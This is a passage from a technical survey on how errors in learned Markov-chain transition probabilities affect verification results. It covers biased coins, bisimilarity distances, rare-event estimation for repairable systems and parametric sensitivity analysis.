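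For larger errors, computing the worst case is better than relying on a general bound. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms that do this for reachability and parity objectives when each next-state distribution may lie anywhere in a given set. In the gambler's ruin, a higher chance of moving up at any position can only help the first player. So if p may lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51 at each position, the first player's chance of winning ranges from 0.018, when p is 0.49 everywhere, to 0.982, when p is 0.51 everywhere.

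## A biased coin and the difference between one property and all properties

In the gambler's ruin, changing p from 0.50 to 0.51 has a large effect because the game continues until one player is 100 wins ahead. The same change has an even larger effect on a coin tossed forever, although no single toss decides the outcome.

Repeated tosses of a fair coin form a Markov chain with two states, heads and tails, and so do tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. In each chain, the probabilities for the next toss don't depend on the current state. The two chains have the same support, and the one-step error between them is 0.01.

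An observer can tell the coins apart by tossing n times and checking whether at least 50.5% of the tosses are heads. No other event in the first n tosses separates the coins better, because sequences with a share of heads above 50.5% are more likely with the biased coin and all others are more likely with the fair one.

| Tosses n | Probability of at least 50.5% heads, fair coin | Same, biased coin | Difference | Bound 1 − (1 − δ)^n |
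|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 | 0.9992 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The biased coin's expected surplus of heads grows in proportion to n, but random variation grows only with √n, so the difference in probability at first grows with √n. The bound allows for errors that immediately decide the outcome, as a failure does in the two-state machine. One extra head in 100 tosses rarely changes the outcome, so the bound is eight times too large in that case.

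### Continuity for one formula

Each event in the table can be written as an LTL formula, and its probability varies continuously with the bias. If the biased coin's chance of heads falls from 0.51 to 0.5001, the probability of at least 50.5% heads in 100,000 tosses falls from 0.9992 to 0.00098, close to the fair coin's 0.00079. Chatterjee's theorem from the previous section shows that this continuity holds for every LTL formula, even with an unlimited horizon, because the coins have the same support.

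But a longer formula distinguishes the fair coin from the new one. The event "at least 50.005% heads in the first billion tosses" again has a probability of about 0.001 for the fair coin and 0.999 for the new one. In general, telling the coins apart this reliably takes about 10/δ² tosses.

No LTL formula has probability 0 for one coin and 1 for the other, because whether a formula has probability 0 or 1 depends only on the support, which is the same for both coins. An event outside LTL can have these probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads exceeds 50.5% with probability 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the coin with a 0.51 chance of heads. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) proves that for any two chains, some event attains the largest possible difference in probability between them. If both chains are known exactly, a program can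 decide in polynomial time whether that difference is 1.

### Why no learned chain is accurate for every LTL formula

Bazille and colleagues' impossibility theorem for LTL follows the same pattern. For any fixed amount of data, some LTL formula requires more accuracy than the data can provide.

Suppose the learner watches a fair coin for a million tosses and uses the observed share of heads as its estimate of the probability of heads. The estimate is typically off by about 0.0005. For the fair coin, the formula "the share of heads in the first ten billion tosses is between 49.999% and 50.001%" has a probability of about 0.95. Under the learner's estimate, its probability is below 0.03 unless the estimate is within 0.00002 of one half, and the chance of the estimate being that close is about 3%. The learner could have avoided this error by seeing the formula first and collecting enough data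 for ten billion tosses, but the same problem would then arise for a formula about a much larger number of tosses.

The theorem adapts a proof from *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, in which Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) ask whether a program can use simulated runs alone to estimate the largest difference between two chains in the probability of any event. For a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, this difference is 0 if the second coin is also fair and 1 if it is not. Suppose a program always stops and gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time. If both coins are fair, then for some number q, the program has at least a 50% chance of answering 0 after reading at most q tosses of the unknown coin. At least half of the 2^q possible sequences must therefore lead to this answer.

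If the unknown coin instead has a small bias ε, each of those sequences still has probability at least (0.5 − ε)^q. The program therefore answers 0 with probability at least (1 − 2ε)^q / 2, although the correct answer is now 1. For q = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 6.8%, which contradicts the assumed limit of 5%.

Knowing p_min or the support does not help, because both outcomes are common and the learner sees them immediately. The difficulty differs from that of the two-button problem, where a single property has an unlimited horizon. Every formula here has a finite horizon, so each is learnable by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, but no single finite horizon covers them all.

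These formulas are also very long. Daca and colleagues write "at least four heads in ten tosses" as a list of the 210 ways to place four heads. For 50,500 heads in 100,000 tosses, the same method gives a list whose length has about 30,000 digits. An automaton that counts the tosses is smaller but still needs about five billion states. Nobody would write such a requirement by hand. Daca and colleagues show that the largest difference can be estimated if one considers only automata up to a fixed size.

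They find several other restrictions that work:

- **Exact sequences.** If an event must name one exact sequence of outcomes, the largest difference between the coins is only 0.0101, for two heads in a row. Longer sequences are too improbable to differ by more.
- **Permanent behaviour.** Formulas built only from "infinitely often" and "from some point on, always" depend on which closed set a run enters. Both coins produce heads infinitely often with probability 1.
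- **Finite precision.** If the engineer knows that the chance of heads is a whole number of percent, about 38,000 tosses are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. Rounding the estimate then removes the error entirely.

The CTL guarantee of Bazille and colleagues avoids the problem because CTL properties refer to sets of states. A chain with two states has only four such sets, so CTL can express only a limited number of different properties of it and cannot count tosses. Discounting longer horizons also helps. Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) study a distance that sums the largest difference at each finite horizon, with less weight on longer horizons. The two coins are close by this measure if the weights fall quickly enough, since they differ little over short horizons.

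### When a PCTL answer flips

Even a single short PCTL formula can be discontinuous. "The next toss is heads with probability at most 0.5" is true of the fair coin and false of any coin biased towards heads, however slightly. The probability changes smoothly with the bias, but the formula's truth value jumps when the probability crosses the threshold.

Nested thresholds can also make a probability jump. For a fair coin, the probability of ever reaching a state from which the next toss is heads with probability above 0.5 is 0, because no such state exists. If the chance of heads is 0.5000001, both states qualify and the probability is 1. The support is the same, but Chatterjee's theorem does not apply because the set of target states has changed.

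*Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012) illustrates the problem with the dice game craps. The player wins if the first roll totals 7 or 11 and loses if it totals 2, 3 or 12. Any other total becomes the player's "point", and the player keeps rolling until they either win by rolling the point again or lose by rolling a 7. After a first roll of 4, the probability of losing on the next roll is exactly 1/6. A requirement that this probability be at most 1/6 therefore holds, but it fails if a program rounds 1/6 to 0.167.

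Their remedy is to check two altered versions of each formula. For a limit of the form "at most p", the strengthened version lowers p by a margin of error and the relaxed version raises it. For "at least p", the strengthened version raises p and the relaxed version lowers it. For a single step, the margin is ε, the precision with which transition probabilities agree. For longer horizons, it is a bound on the resulting error in the reachability probability. The formula is robust if every state either satisfies the strengthened version or fails the relaxed one, and the same holds for every formula nested inside it. The answer for an approximate model then also holds for the original.

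Rounding the craps probabilities to three decimals gives ε = 0.002. The formula "the next roll loses with probability at most γ" is robust unless γ is within about 0.002 of a probability that occurs in the game, such as 1/9 or 1/6. It is therefore robust for γ = 0.17 but inconclusive for γ = 1/6. Keeping more decimals narrows the range of inconclusive values, but a γ equal to the true probability remains inconclusive at any precision.

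The weak part of the method is the margin for longer horizons. For craps, the general bound of D'Innocenzo and colleagues is ε(6 + 3ε)^(k−1) after k steps, which is already 2.6 at five steps. They replace it with ε(5/6 + 3ε)^(k−1), which shrinks as the horizon grows, but this ignores that a player who has won stays in the winning state. Suppose the chance of winning on each roll is 0.001 higher with a point of 4 than with a point of 10, and the chance of rolling again is 0.001 lower. After two rolls, the chance of having won is 0.0017 higher, twice the replacement bound. Their bound for an unlimited horizon requires a chain whose long-run behavior does not depend on where it started, which excludes a game that ends in either a win or a loss.

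Other bounds can supply the margin. Spork, Baier and colleagues note in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) that the bound from the two-state machine, 1 − (1 − ε)^k, also holds for ε-bisimilar states. At five steps it is about 0.01. For an unlimited horizon, the absorption-time bound works well here. A game lasts 3.4 rolls on average, and the player wins with probability 244/495, or about 0.493. As long as the support is correct, a one-step error of up to 0.0008 therefore cannot change whether the player wins with probability at least 0.49.

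### Merging equivalent states

Many tools merge states that behave alike to shrink a model before checking it. Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same label, such as "working" or "failed", and the same total probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. In craps, points of 4 and 10 are bisimilar because there are three ways to roll each. Points of 5 and 9 are also bisimilar, as are 6 and 8, so merging reduces the game from nine states to six.

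This merging is exact for the model as written, but small errors in the probabilities break the equivalence. Allowing a tolerance creates another problem, because similarity is then no longer transitive. With a tolerance of 1/36, a point of 4 is similar to 5 and 5 is similar to 6, but 4 is not similar to 6. The chances of winning from these points are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.45, so merging all three would combine states whose chances differ by up to 0.12.

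The probabilistic bisimilarity distance measures how differently two states behave over an unlimited horizon. A coupling generates a run from each state by drawing the next states of both runs together. This may correlate the runs but leaves each run's own probabilities unchanged. The distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two runs ever have different labels at the same step. It is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it limits how much their probabilities of satisfying any LTL property can differ.

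Suppose someone tosses each of two coins until it lands tails, and the chance of tails is 0.50 for one coin and 0.51 for the other. On each toss, the best coupling makes both coins land tails with probability 0.50, both land heads with probability 0.49, and the results differ with probability 0.01. The distance d between the coins therefore satisfies d = 0.01 + 0.49d, so d is about 0.0196. This distance goes to 0 as the bias does.

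The two-state machine is the simplest case in which the distance jumps. Two copies of a machine that never fails are bisimilar, so their distance is 0. If one copy instead fails with probability ε per step, it eventually fails with probability 1, so the distance is 1 for every positive ε.

The distance can jump even when the support stays the same. Suppose a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 are both tossed forever. Under any coupling, they land differently with probability at least 0.01 on each toss, so they eventually differ with probability 1. Jaeger, Mao and colleagues pointed out this discontinuity in *Continuity properties of distances for Markov processes* (2014). Discounting the distance removes it. They also found that two desirable kinds of continuity conflict with each other, and that none of the natural distances they considered had both.

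### Robust bisimilarity

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter equivalence that avoids the jump. Two states are robustly bisimilar if their runs can be coupled so that the labels always match and the runs meet in the same state with probability 1. After meeting, both runs use the same transition probabilities, even if these are wrong, so they can stay together forever, and errors can separate them only before they meet.

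By the same reasoning as for the absorption-time bound, the distance under a one-step error of δ is therefore at most 2δ times the expected time until the runs meet. The coins that stop at tails meet in the stopped state after two tosses on average. The two working machines never meet because each has its own working state, and the same is true of the two coins tossed forever.

The algorithm of Fatmi and colleagues finds the robustly bisimilar states by starting from ordinary bisimilarity and repeating three steps until nothing changes. It first discards pairs that have no path to a meeting through the remaining pairs. It then removes pairs that prevent the relation from being an equivalence. Last, it refines the remaining groups until equivalent states again have equal probabilities of moving to each group. The running time grows at most with the sixth power of the number of states.

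They added the algorithm to PRISM and tested it on 170 models. It finished in under a minute on 152 of them and ran out of memory on ten. For many models the two equivalences gave the same result, but in some the difference was very large:

| Model | States | After ordinary merging | After robust merging | Time for robust merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol (crowds) | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 49 minutes |
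| File-transfer protocol (brp) | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 103 seconds |
| Random set selection | 8,196 | 19 | 27 | 22 seconds |

Ordinary merging took less than a fifth of a second in each of these cases. Robust merging kept about 35% of the states that ordinary merging removed in the anonymity protocol and 53% in the file-transfer protocol, because a small error can break the equivalences involved.

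Those reductions merge bisimilar states, which changes neither the answers for the learned chain nor the error in that chain. The danger is in assuming that the equivalence also holds in the real system, for example by verifying one machine and applying the result to its copy. The test is also cautious because it considers perturbations that add transitions. Two separate absorbing states with the same label are not robustly bisimilar, since an error could give one of them an exit, but an engineer who knows that neither has an exit can safely merge them.

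### Exactly when the distance is continuous

In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues proved that robust bisimilarity prevents jumps from distance 0 and conjectured that no weaker condition does. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture and extends it to states that are not bisimilar. A distance of d between two states is continuous exactly when some coupling makes their runs meet in the same state with probability 1 − d.

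Under such a coupling, the runs always eventually show different labels or meet. Without such a coupling, some runs continue forever without doing either, and an arbitrarily small error can make their labels differ. In one example, under the best coupling, the runs show different labels with probability 1/4, meet with probability 1/4, and stay apart but indistinguishable with probability 1/2. A small perturbation raises the distance from 1/4 to 3/4.

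A small distance can therefore be misleading. In another example, a state s has distance 0.05 from both t and u. An engineer who accepts an error of 0.1 could compute a reachability probability for s and use it for t and u. If the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, this remains safe for t, because its distance from s grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation. But the distance between s and u jumps to 1 at the smallest perturbation in the example, so the probability for s can no longer safely be used for u.

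Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all pairs with a continuous distance. It lists the pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly so, then adds any pair for which every optimal coupling can lead to a pair already on the list, until there are no more to add. The distance is continuous for the pairs left off the list. The experiments covered only small models, because computing the distances takes a lot of memory. The distance was continuous for only 8.3% of pairs in a 173-state version of the file-transfer protocol, but for 94.6% in a 57-state model of synchronising oscillators. On most models the continuity check took no longer than computing the distances.

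The criterion identifies where jumps can occur but does not bound their size. Fatmi and colleagues leave that question open, along with the case where the engineer knows the support. Knowing the support would rule out the jump for the two machines but not for the two coins.

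## Very small failure probabilities in a system of nine components with repair

Small errors in transition probabilities can greatly change the probability of a rare failure, as they did for the server's queue. They can do the same in systems with redundant parts, which fail completely only when many components are out of order at once. Bazille and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on a system with three types of component and three components of each type. Components fail at random, and repairs restore them. Each type can have zero to three failed components, so the system has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states, connected by 204 transitions. The quantity of interest is the probability that all nine components fail before the system returns to a state with no failures.

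This probability also determines the mean time to failure. Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin (2017) describe a common estimate that divides an average time over cycles, each starting at full health, by the probability of failure within one cycle. Only the average is easy to estimate by simulation. If the estimated probability is three times too high, the estimated mean time to failure is a third of what it should be.

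### Counting transitions and counting failures

Suppose an engineer records many runs that start at full health and end either there or in complete failure. To estimate the failure probability, the engineer can take the share of runs that failed, or can learn a chain by counting transitions and solve its equations. Bazille and colleagues prove that the two estimates are identical.

For example, take 1,000 runs of a smaller system with three components. Every run begins with a failure. The data contain 1,240 visits to the state with one failed component, and 250 of these lead to a second failure. The state with two failed components therefore has 250 visits, of which 240 lead to a repair and 10 to complete failure. If x is the learned chain's failure probability from the state with one failed component, then

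x = (250/1,240) × (10/250 + (240/250)x),

which gives x = 0.01. This is exactly the share of runs that failed, 10 out of 1,000.

Bazille and colleagues prove the general result by replacing the observed runs with an equivalent set. A shorter argument uses the expected numbers of visits from the three-state chain. Whenever a run enters an intermediate state, it also leaves it, so the observed average visits per run satisfy the same equations as the expected visits in the learned chain. The observed number of failures per run is the sum of each state's average visits multiplied by its observed frequency of moving to complete failure.

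Learning the chain therefore neither improves precision nor requires extra runs. The learner achieved an error of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence in at most 38,000 runs on protocol models with up to 1.7 quadrillion states, because it visits only a tiny part of such a model.

A learned chain can be more precise than a direct count if some runs start in states other than full health. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) compares the mean squared errors of the two estimates for large data sets. Their ratio depends on the share of visits to later states that come from runs that had already passed through the starting state. When every run starts at full health, all of these visits come from such runs, and the two errors are equal. If the engineer also starts some runs with six components switched off, the learned chain can use what happens next in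 those runs, while the direct count cannot. In a simulation with five starting states whose runs soon mixed, the learned chain's mean squared error was about a fifth of the direct estimate's.

### Data for one property and for all CTL properties

With an accepted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Bazille and colleagues needed 1,386 observed transitions on average to estimate the probability of complete failure. Learning a chain for every CTL property took 1,872,863 transitions, about 1,350 times as many. They ran the CTL test only once because it took so long.

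The difference comes from the rarest states. CTL properties include properties about what happens after all nine components have failed, so the learner must visit that state many times. It can estimate the probability of complete failure without visiting that state, because under the stopping rule, 46 runs without a complete failure are enough to put the probability within 0.1 of zero.

### An error of 0.01 on a probability of one in a million

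Bazille and colleagues call the probability of complete failure extremely small but do not give a figure. With an accepted error of 0.01, the stopping rule is satisfied after 489 runs without a failure, which gives an estimate of 0. If the true probability were one in a million, this estimate would be correct to within 0.01, but that margin would be 10,000 times the true probability. The probability in their model is probably higher, since 1.9 million transitions were enough for repeated visits to the state of complete failure. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 61% chance of completing 489 runs without a failure.

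A useful guarantee has to limit the relative error. If p is the failure probability, N runs contain Np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The observed number is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average about 95% of the time, so a relative error of 10% requires

1.96 × √(Np) ≤ 0.1 × Np, or Np ≥ 384.

The engineer therefore needs about 384 failures, which takes about 384 million runs when p is one in a million. If each run lasts an hour, the runs add up to about 44,000 years of operation.

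That calculation uses the normal approximation. The Chernoff bound, which is valid for any number of runs, limits the chance of a relative error above 10% to 2e^(−Np/300). Reducing this bound to 5% takes about 1,107 expected failures, or 1.1 billion runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires 184 trillion runs for the same precision.

### What independent components save

An engineer who knows how the system is built can avoid most of this work. Suppose first that nine components run through a mission without repair and fail independently. The probability that all of them fail is the product of their failure probabilities. If each estimate is within 10% of the true value, the product is too high by a factor of at most 1.1^9, or about 2.4, or too low by a factor of at most 1/0.9^9, or about 2.6.

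Estimating the separate probabilities takes little data because none of them is small. If nine equally reliable components have a joint failure probability of one in a million, each fails with probability 0.215. About 2,800 missions are enough to estimate all nine probabilities to within 10% with 95% confidence. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel, so about 12,600 missions are enough to estimate the product to within 10%. Reaching the same accuracy by counting joint failures would take 384 million missions.

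Repair changes the calculation only slightly if each component has its own repairer. The expected number of complete failures per cycle is then

(product of all failure rates / product of all repair rates) × (sum of repair rates / sum of failure rates).

When complete failure is rare, this is almost equal to its probability. Making every failure rate 10% too high multiplies the result by 1.1^8, or about 2.1. The exponent is 8 rather than 9 because every cycle begins with a failure, whatever the rates are. If every repair rate is also 10% too low, the result is about 5 times too high.

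If each of the 204 transition probabilities is known only to within 10%, the diagram argument from the gambler's ruin, applied to the 63 undecided states, guarantees only that the failure probability is correct to within a factor of 1.1^126, or about 160,000. The product gives a much tighter bound because a few component rates determine all of the transition probabilities.

### Failures with a common cause

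The saving depends on the components failing independently, and a very small departure from independence can matter more than all the errors in the rates. Suppose one in 10,000 of each component's failures comes from an event, such as a flood, that disables all nine at once. In the example without repair, this event has a probability of 0.215/10,000, or about 21.5 in a million, per mission. The probability of complete failure is then more than 22 times the product of the nine components' failure probabilities.

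The component data would barely change. Each component would still fail in about 21.5% of missions, and there would be a 76% chance of no flood in 12,600 missions. It would take about 30 million missions with no complete failure to show with 95% confidence that common causes add at most one in ten million to the probability of complete failure. Stronger dependence would be easier to notice. For instance, if components of the same type always failed together, all nine would fail in one mission in a hundred.

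Tuffin's *Rare event simulation* defines a general class of repair systems in which one component's failure can spread to others. An engineer can therefore include common causes of failure in the chain, but has to know which ones exist and how likely they are. Evidence that components fail independently has to come mainly from the design, such as separate power supplies and locations. Without that evidence, the engineer has to rely on counting complete failures.

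### Importance sampling step by step

When the transition probabilities are known, importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability from simulations in which the event is common. *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains* (Jegourel, Wang and Sun, 2019) illustrates the method with a four-state chain. From the start, the system moves to a degraded state with probability 0.0001 and otherwise ends in a safe absorbing state. From the degraded state, it fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns to the start. The probability of ever failing is about 5 × 10^-6, so ordinary simulation needs about 77 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

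Importance sampling takes three steps:

1. Choose new transition probabilities that make failure common. Here, the moves to the degraded state and from there to failure can both have probability 0.5.
2. Simulate runs with the new probabilities. Each run starts with a weight of 1, and at every transition the program multiplies the weight by the original probability divided by the new one.
3. Average the results over all runs, counting each failed run as its weight and every other run as 0.

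A run that goes straight to failure has a weight of (0.0001/0.5) × (0.05/0.5) = 0.00002. A quarter of the runs do this, so they add 0.000005 to the average, which is almost the entire failure probability. About 1,150 runs now give a relative error of 10%.

Under the ideal scheme, every run fails and has the same weight, which equals the failure probability. A single run would then give that probability, but finding the scheme requires already knowing it, so programs search for a good approximation instead. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the popular cross-entropy method, which adjusts the scheme over a sequence of increasingly rare events. For the nine components, it could first make three simultaneous failures common, then six and finally nine.

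*Path-ZVA* (2018) presents another method, which searches the chain for the paths to failure with the fewest rare transitions and needs to examine only part of the state space. The method works well for systems that are dependable because their components are reliable, but less well for systems that rely on redundancy, such as the nine-component system.

### When the weights come from a learned chain

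The second step requires the original transition probabilities, and an engineer with a learned chain has only estimates. Suppose the estimates in the four-state chain are 0.0003 instead of 0.0001 and 0.0498 instead of 0.05. Each is off by 0.0002, but the learned chain's failure probability is 1.494 × 10^-5, almost three times the true value.

With the ideal scheme for the learned chain, every run has a weight of exactly 1.494 × 10^-5. The confidence interval then has zero width and excludes the true value. Simulating more runs cannot reveal the mistake, because every run estimates the failure probability of the learned chain.

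Jegourel and colleagues therefore give each transition probability a range. They simulate runs as before, then recompute the weights for other chains within the ranges to look for the lowest and highest estimates. Their program draws candidate chains at random and stops when 1,000 in a row give no new minimum or maximum. The final confidence interval extends from the lowest estimate to the highest, with a margin for simulation error at each end.

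They compared the two methods in 100 experiments per model, with 10,000 simulated runs in each:

| Model | True probability | Average interval from the learned chain alone | Contains the true value | Average interval using ranges | Contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state chain | 5.0 × 10^-6 | 14.94 × 10^-6 (zero width) | 0% | 2.49 to 27 × 10^-6 | 100% |
| Twelve components with repair | 1.179 × 10^-7 | 1.104 to 1.171 × 10^-7 | 27% | 1.029 to 1.216 × 10^-7 | 75% |
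| Water treatment plant | unknown | 0.012 to 0.017 | unknown | 0.007 to 0.022 | unknown |

For the four-state chain, the wider interval is correct but spans a factor of eleven, because the engineer knows only that the first transition's probability lies between 0.00005 and 0.00055.

The twelve-component system has four components of each of three types, and a single parameter α determines all the failure rates. The true α was 0.1, but the estimate was 0.0995. This 0.5% error lowers the estimated probability of complete failure by about 5%, because complete failure requires many component failures and the error affects each one. The ranges included the true α, but the wider intervals contained the true probability only 75% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The random search may have stopped before finding the extreme chains. Importance sampling also underestimated its simulation error,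 since its intervals missed even the learned chain's failure probability in 20% of experiments.

Redundancy has less effect on the sensitivity to α in a larger repair system with 30 components and 40,820 states. This system fails when all components of any one type are down, and one type has only three components. After one of those three fails, the system fails if the other two also go down, so the failure probability grows roughly with the square of α. Overestimating α by 10% raises the failure probability by about 21%, whereas the same error would nearly triple it in the twelve-component system.

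Jegourel and colleagues assumed an α of 0.001 for the larger system, plus or minus about 18%. The ordinary intervals ran from about 7.4 to 7.5 × 10^-7, and the intervals that allowed for the range in α ran from 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^-7. The wider intervals would contain the true probability for any α between 0.00088 and 0.00112, which is only about two thirds of the assumed range.

The water treatment model is the only one learned from the logs of a real plant, a small-scale testbed in Singapore. It has 70 states, and the event is that the water rises above a set level within 30 steps. Some of the ordinary confidence intervals from separate experiments did not overlap. The wider intervals were more consistent with one another, but nobody knows the true probability, so the test cannot show whether they contained it.

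### Rare-event methods from 2025 and 2026

A learned model can safely guide importance sampling if the weights are computed from known probabilities. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) considers a slow simulator with random inputs. A surrogate, which is a faster approximation of the simulator, helps choose the inputs to test, but the weights use the known input distribution. As long as the scheme can still select every input that leads to failure, a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

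*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds protection against a surrogate that misses some failures by drawing part of the sample from the original distribution, which limits the weights. If a tenth of the sample comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. Both methods require the true input distribution, and an engineer who has only estimated the transition probabilities does not have it.

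Importance splitting does not require changing any probabilities. It divides the states into layers around the failure and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each layer to the next (*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2025). In the version called Fixed Effort, each stage starts from the runs that reached the previous layer (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026).

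In the nine-component system, each layer could correspond to a number of failed components. After the first failure, eight steps remain. If each step has a probability of 0.178, the probability of completing all eight is one in a million, and about 14,000 partial runs per step give a relative error of roughly 10%. When repairs take a fixed time, the number of failed components is a less precise measure of danger, because a component that is about to return to service is less dangerous than one that has just failed. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* therefore derives the layers from the timers as well.

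Splitting reproduces a learned chain's errors when it is used in a simulation of that chain, as importance sampling does. On a test rig that an engineer can set to any state, splitting would instead provide real data about the states close to failure. The partial runs would also include common-cause failures, but only those likely enough to occur during the test.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the distribution itself is slightly wrong. It measures the error by the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's setting, the inputs follow a normal distribution and failure occurs in a region r standard deviations from the center. As r grows, the nominal failure probability falls exponentially, but the worst case within a Wasserstein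 distance of w falls no faster than about w²/r².

Moving a very small probability a long way adds little to the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. For example, suppose failure means that a normally distributed load exceeds its mean by six standard deviations, which has a nominal probability of about one in a billion. If the distribution may be wrong by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01 standard deviations, the worst-case failure probability is at least 2.7 in a million, about 2,700 times the nominal value. In the nine-component system, a rare flood likewise moves a little probability directly from full health to complete failure.

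Ahn and colleagues compute the worst case by enlarging the failure region enough to account for the permitted error, then estimating the larger region's nominal probability with importance sampling. For a fixed large sample, the relative error of their estimate shrinks as the failure becomes rarer. The engineer still has to choose w. At six standard deviations, doubling w from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the lower bound on the worst-case probability from 2.7 to about 11 in a million.

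## Which parameter matters most for a delivery vehicle on slippery ground

An engineer who can make only a few more measurements has to choose which transition probability to measure. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, study this choice with a vehicle that follows a fixed route across a grid, collects a package and takes it to a warehouse. At each step the vehicle may slip and stay where it is, with a probability that depends only on which of five types of terrain it is on. The engineer estimates each of the five slipping probabilities from 12 to 60 trials. The expected trip length is 25.51 steps with these estimates, compared with 21.62 with the true probabilities.

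### Transition probabilities as symbols

A parametric Markov chain has symbols in place of some transition probabilities, and the same symbol can appear in many states. For example, all cells of terrain 1 share the slipping probability v₁. The answer to a verification question is then a formula in these symbols instead of a number.

In the smallest example, a run in state 1 moves to the target with probability a, moves to a trap with probability b, and otherwise stays. The reachability probability x satisfies x = (1 − a − b)x + a, so

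x = a/(a + b).

With a = b = 0.001, this is the three-state chain with two rare exits, and x is 0.5. In general, the answer is a ratio of two polynomials, because solving linear equations requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, give the example of a die that a program simulates by tossing two coins, which land heads with probabilities x and y. One of the six faces comes up with probability

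x(1 − x)(1 − y)/(1 − xy).

This is 1/6 if both coins are fair, and 0.1 if x = 0.4 and y = 0.7.

Such a formula holds only for values that keep every symbolic transition possible, which *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025) calls graph-preserving. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (2018) points out that setting a symbol to zero can remove a transition and so change the chain's graph. If a and b are both zero, a/(a + b) is undefined, although the reachability probability is 0.

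The vehicle needs 1/(1 − v) steps on average to leave a cell with slipping probability v. The published figures fit a route with four moves on terrain 1, one on terrain 2, five on terrain 4 and three on terrain 5, which has an expected length of

4/(1 − v₁) + 1/(1 − v₂) + 5/(1 − v₄) + 3/(1 − v₅).

This gives 25.51 for the estimates before rounding and 21.62 for the true values. Terrain 3 is missing because the route never crosses it.

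### How tools find the formula and why it can become too large

Daws introduced parametric Markov chains in 2004, and Lanotte and colleagues introduced them independently. Daws treated the transition probabilities as letters and every path to the target as a word. A standard algorithm describes all these words with a regular expression, which a program converts into a ratio of polynomials. According to the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012), the size of the regular expression for a chain with n states can grow like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is faster than any polynomial.

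Hahn and colleagues' tool PARAM avoids the regular expression by working with the ratios directly. It removes one state at a time. It first deletes the state's transition to itself and rescales the others, which in the smallest example turns a and b into a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). It then adds shortcuts that bypass the state. The same method works for expected rewards. The computation each step requires depends on how large the ratios have become (*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019)).

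PARAM keeps the ratios small by cancelling common factors after each step. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein explain in *Parametric Markov Chains* (2017) that this cancellation takes polynomial time with one symbol but requires a lot of computation with several. They use a variant of Gaussian elimination, probably due to the nineteenth-century mathematician Camille Jordan, that divides only by known factors.

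No method can avoid the growth entirely if it has to write the polynomials out term by term. Suppose a run must pass k checks in a row and fails check i with probability xᵢ. It reaches the end with probability

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x_k),

which has 2^k terms when multiplied out, or more than a million for 20 checks. Hutschenreiter and colleagues used a similar family of chains to refute a claim by Lanotte and colleagues that polynomial time is always enough. The factored form of this product is short, and some tools save space by storing repeated parts of a formula only once.

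Densely connected chains are harder. When every state led to every other and each transition had its own symbol, the method of Hutschenreiter and colleagues took 221 seconds for six states and 42 symbols. The two existing solvers in Storm, a widely used model checker, ran past the 30-minute limit, as every method did with seven states. Much larger chains can be easy if they have few symbols and a simple structure. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, Jansen and colleagues report a formula of 4,640 terms that took about 90 seconds to compute.

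### The derivative without the formula

To rank the parameters, an engineer needs only the derivative of the answer with respect to each one, and can calculate it without the formula. Let x list the expected number of remaining steps from each state, and let r be 1 for every unfinished state and 0 for the finished one. Then

x = r + Px,

where P holds the transition probabilities, with zeros in the row of the finished state. If v is a parameter, differentiating both sides gives

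∂x/∂v = (∂P/∂v)x + P(∂x/∂v),

and moving the last term to the left gives

(I − P) ∂x/∂v = (∂P/∂v)x.

For a single cell with slipping probability v, the left side is (1 − v) times the derivative. The right side is the average time needed to leave the cell, 1/(1 − v), because a higher v makes the vehicle more likely to stay in the cell instead of moving on. Dividing by 1 − v gives a derivative of 1/(1 − v)². At v = 0.5 this is 4, so the four cells of terrain 1 together have a derivative of 16.

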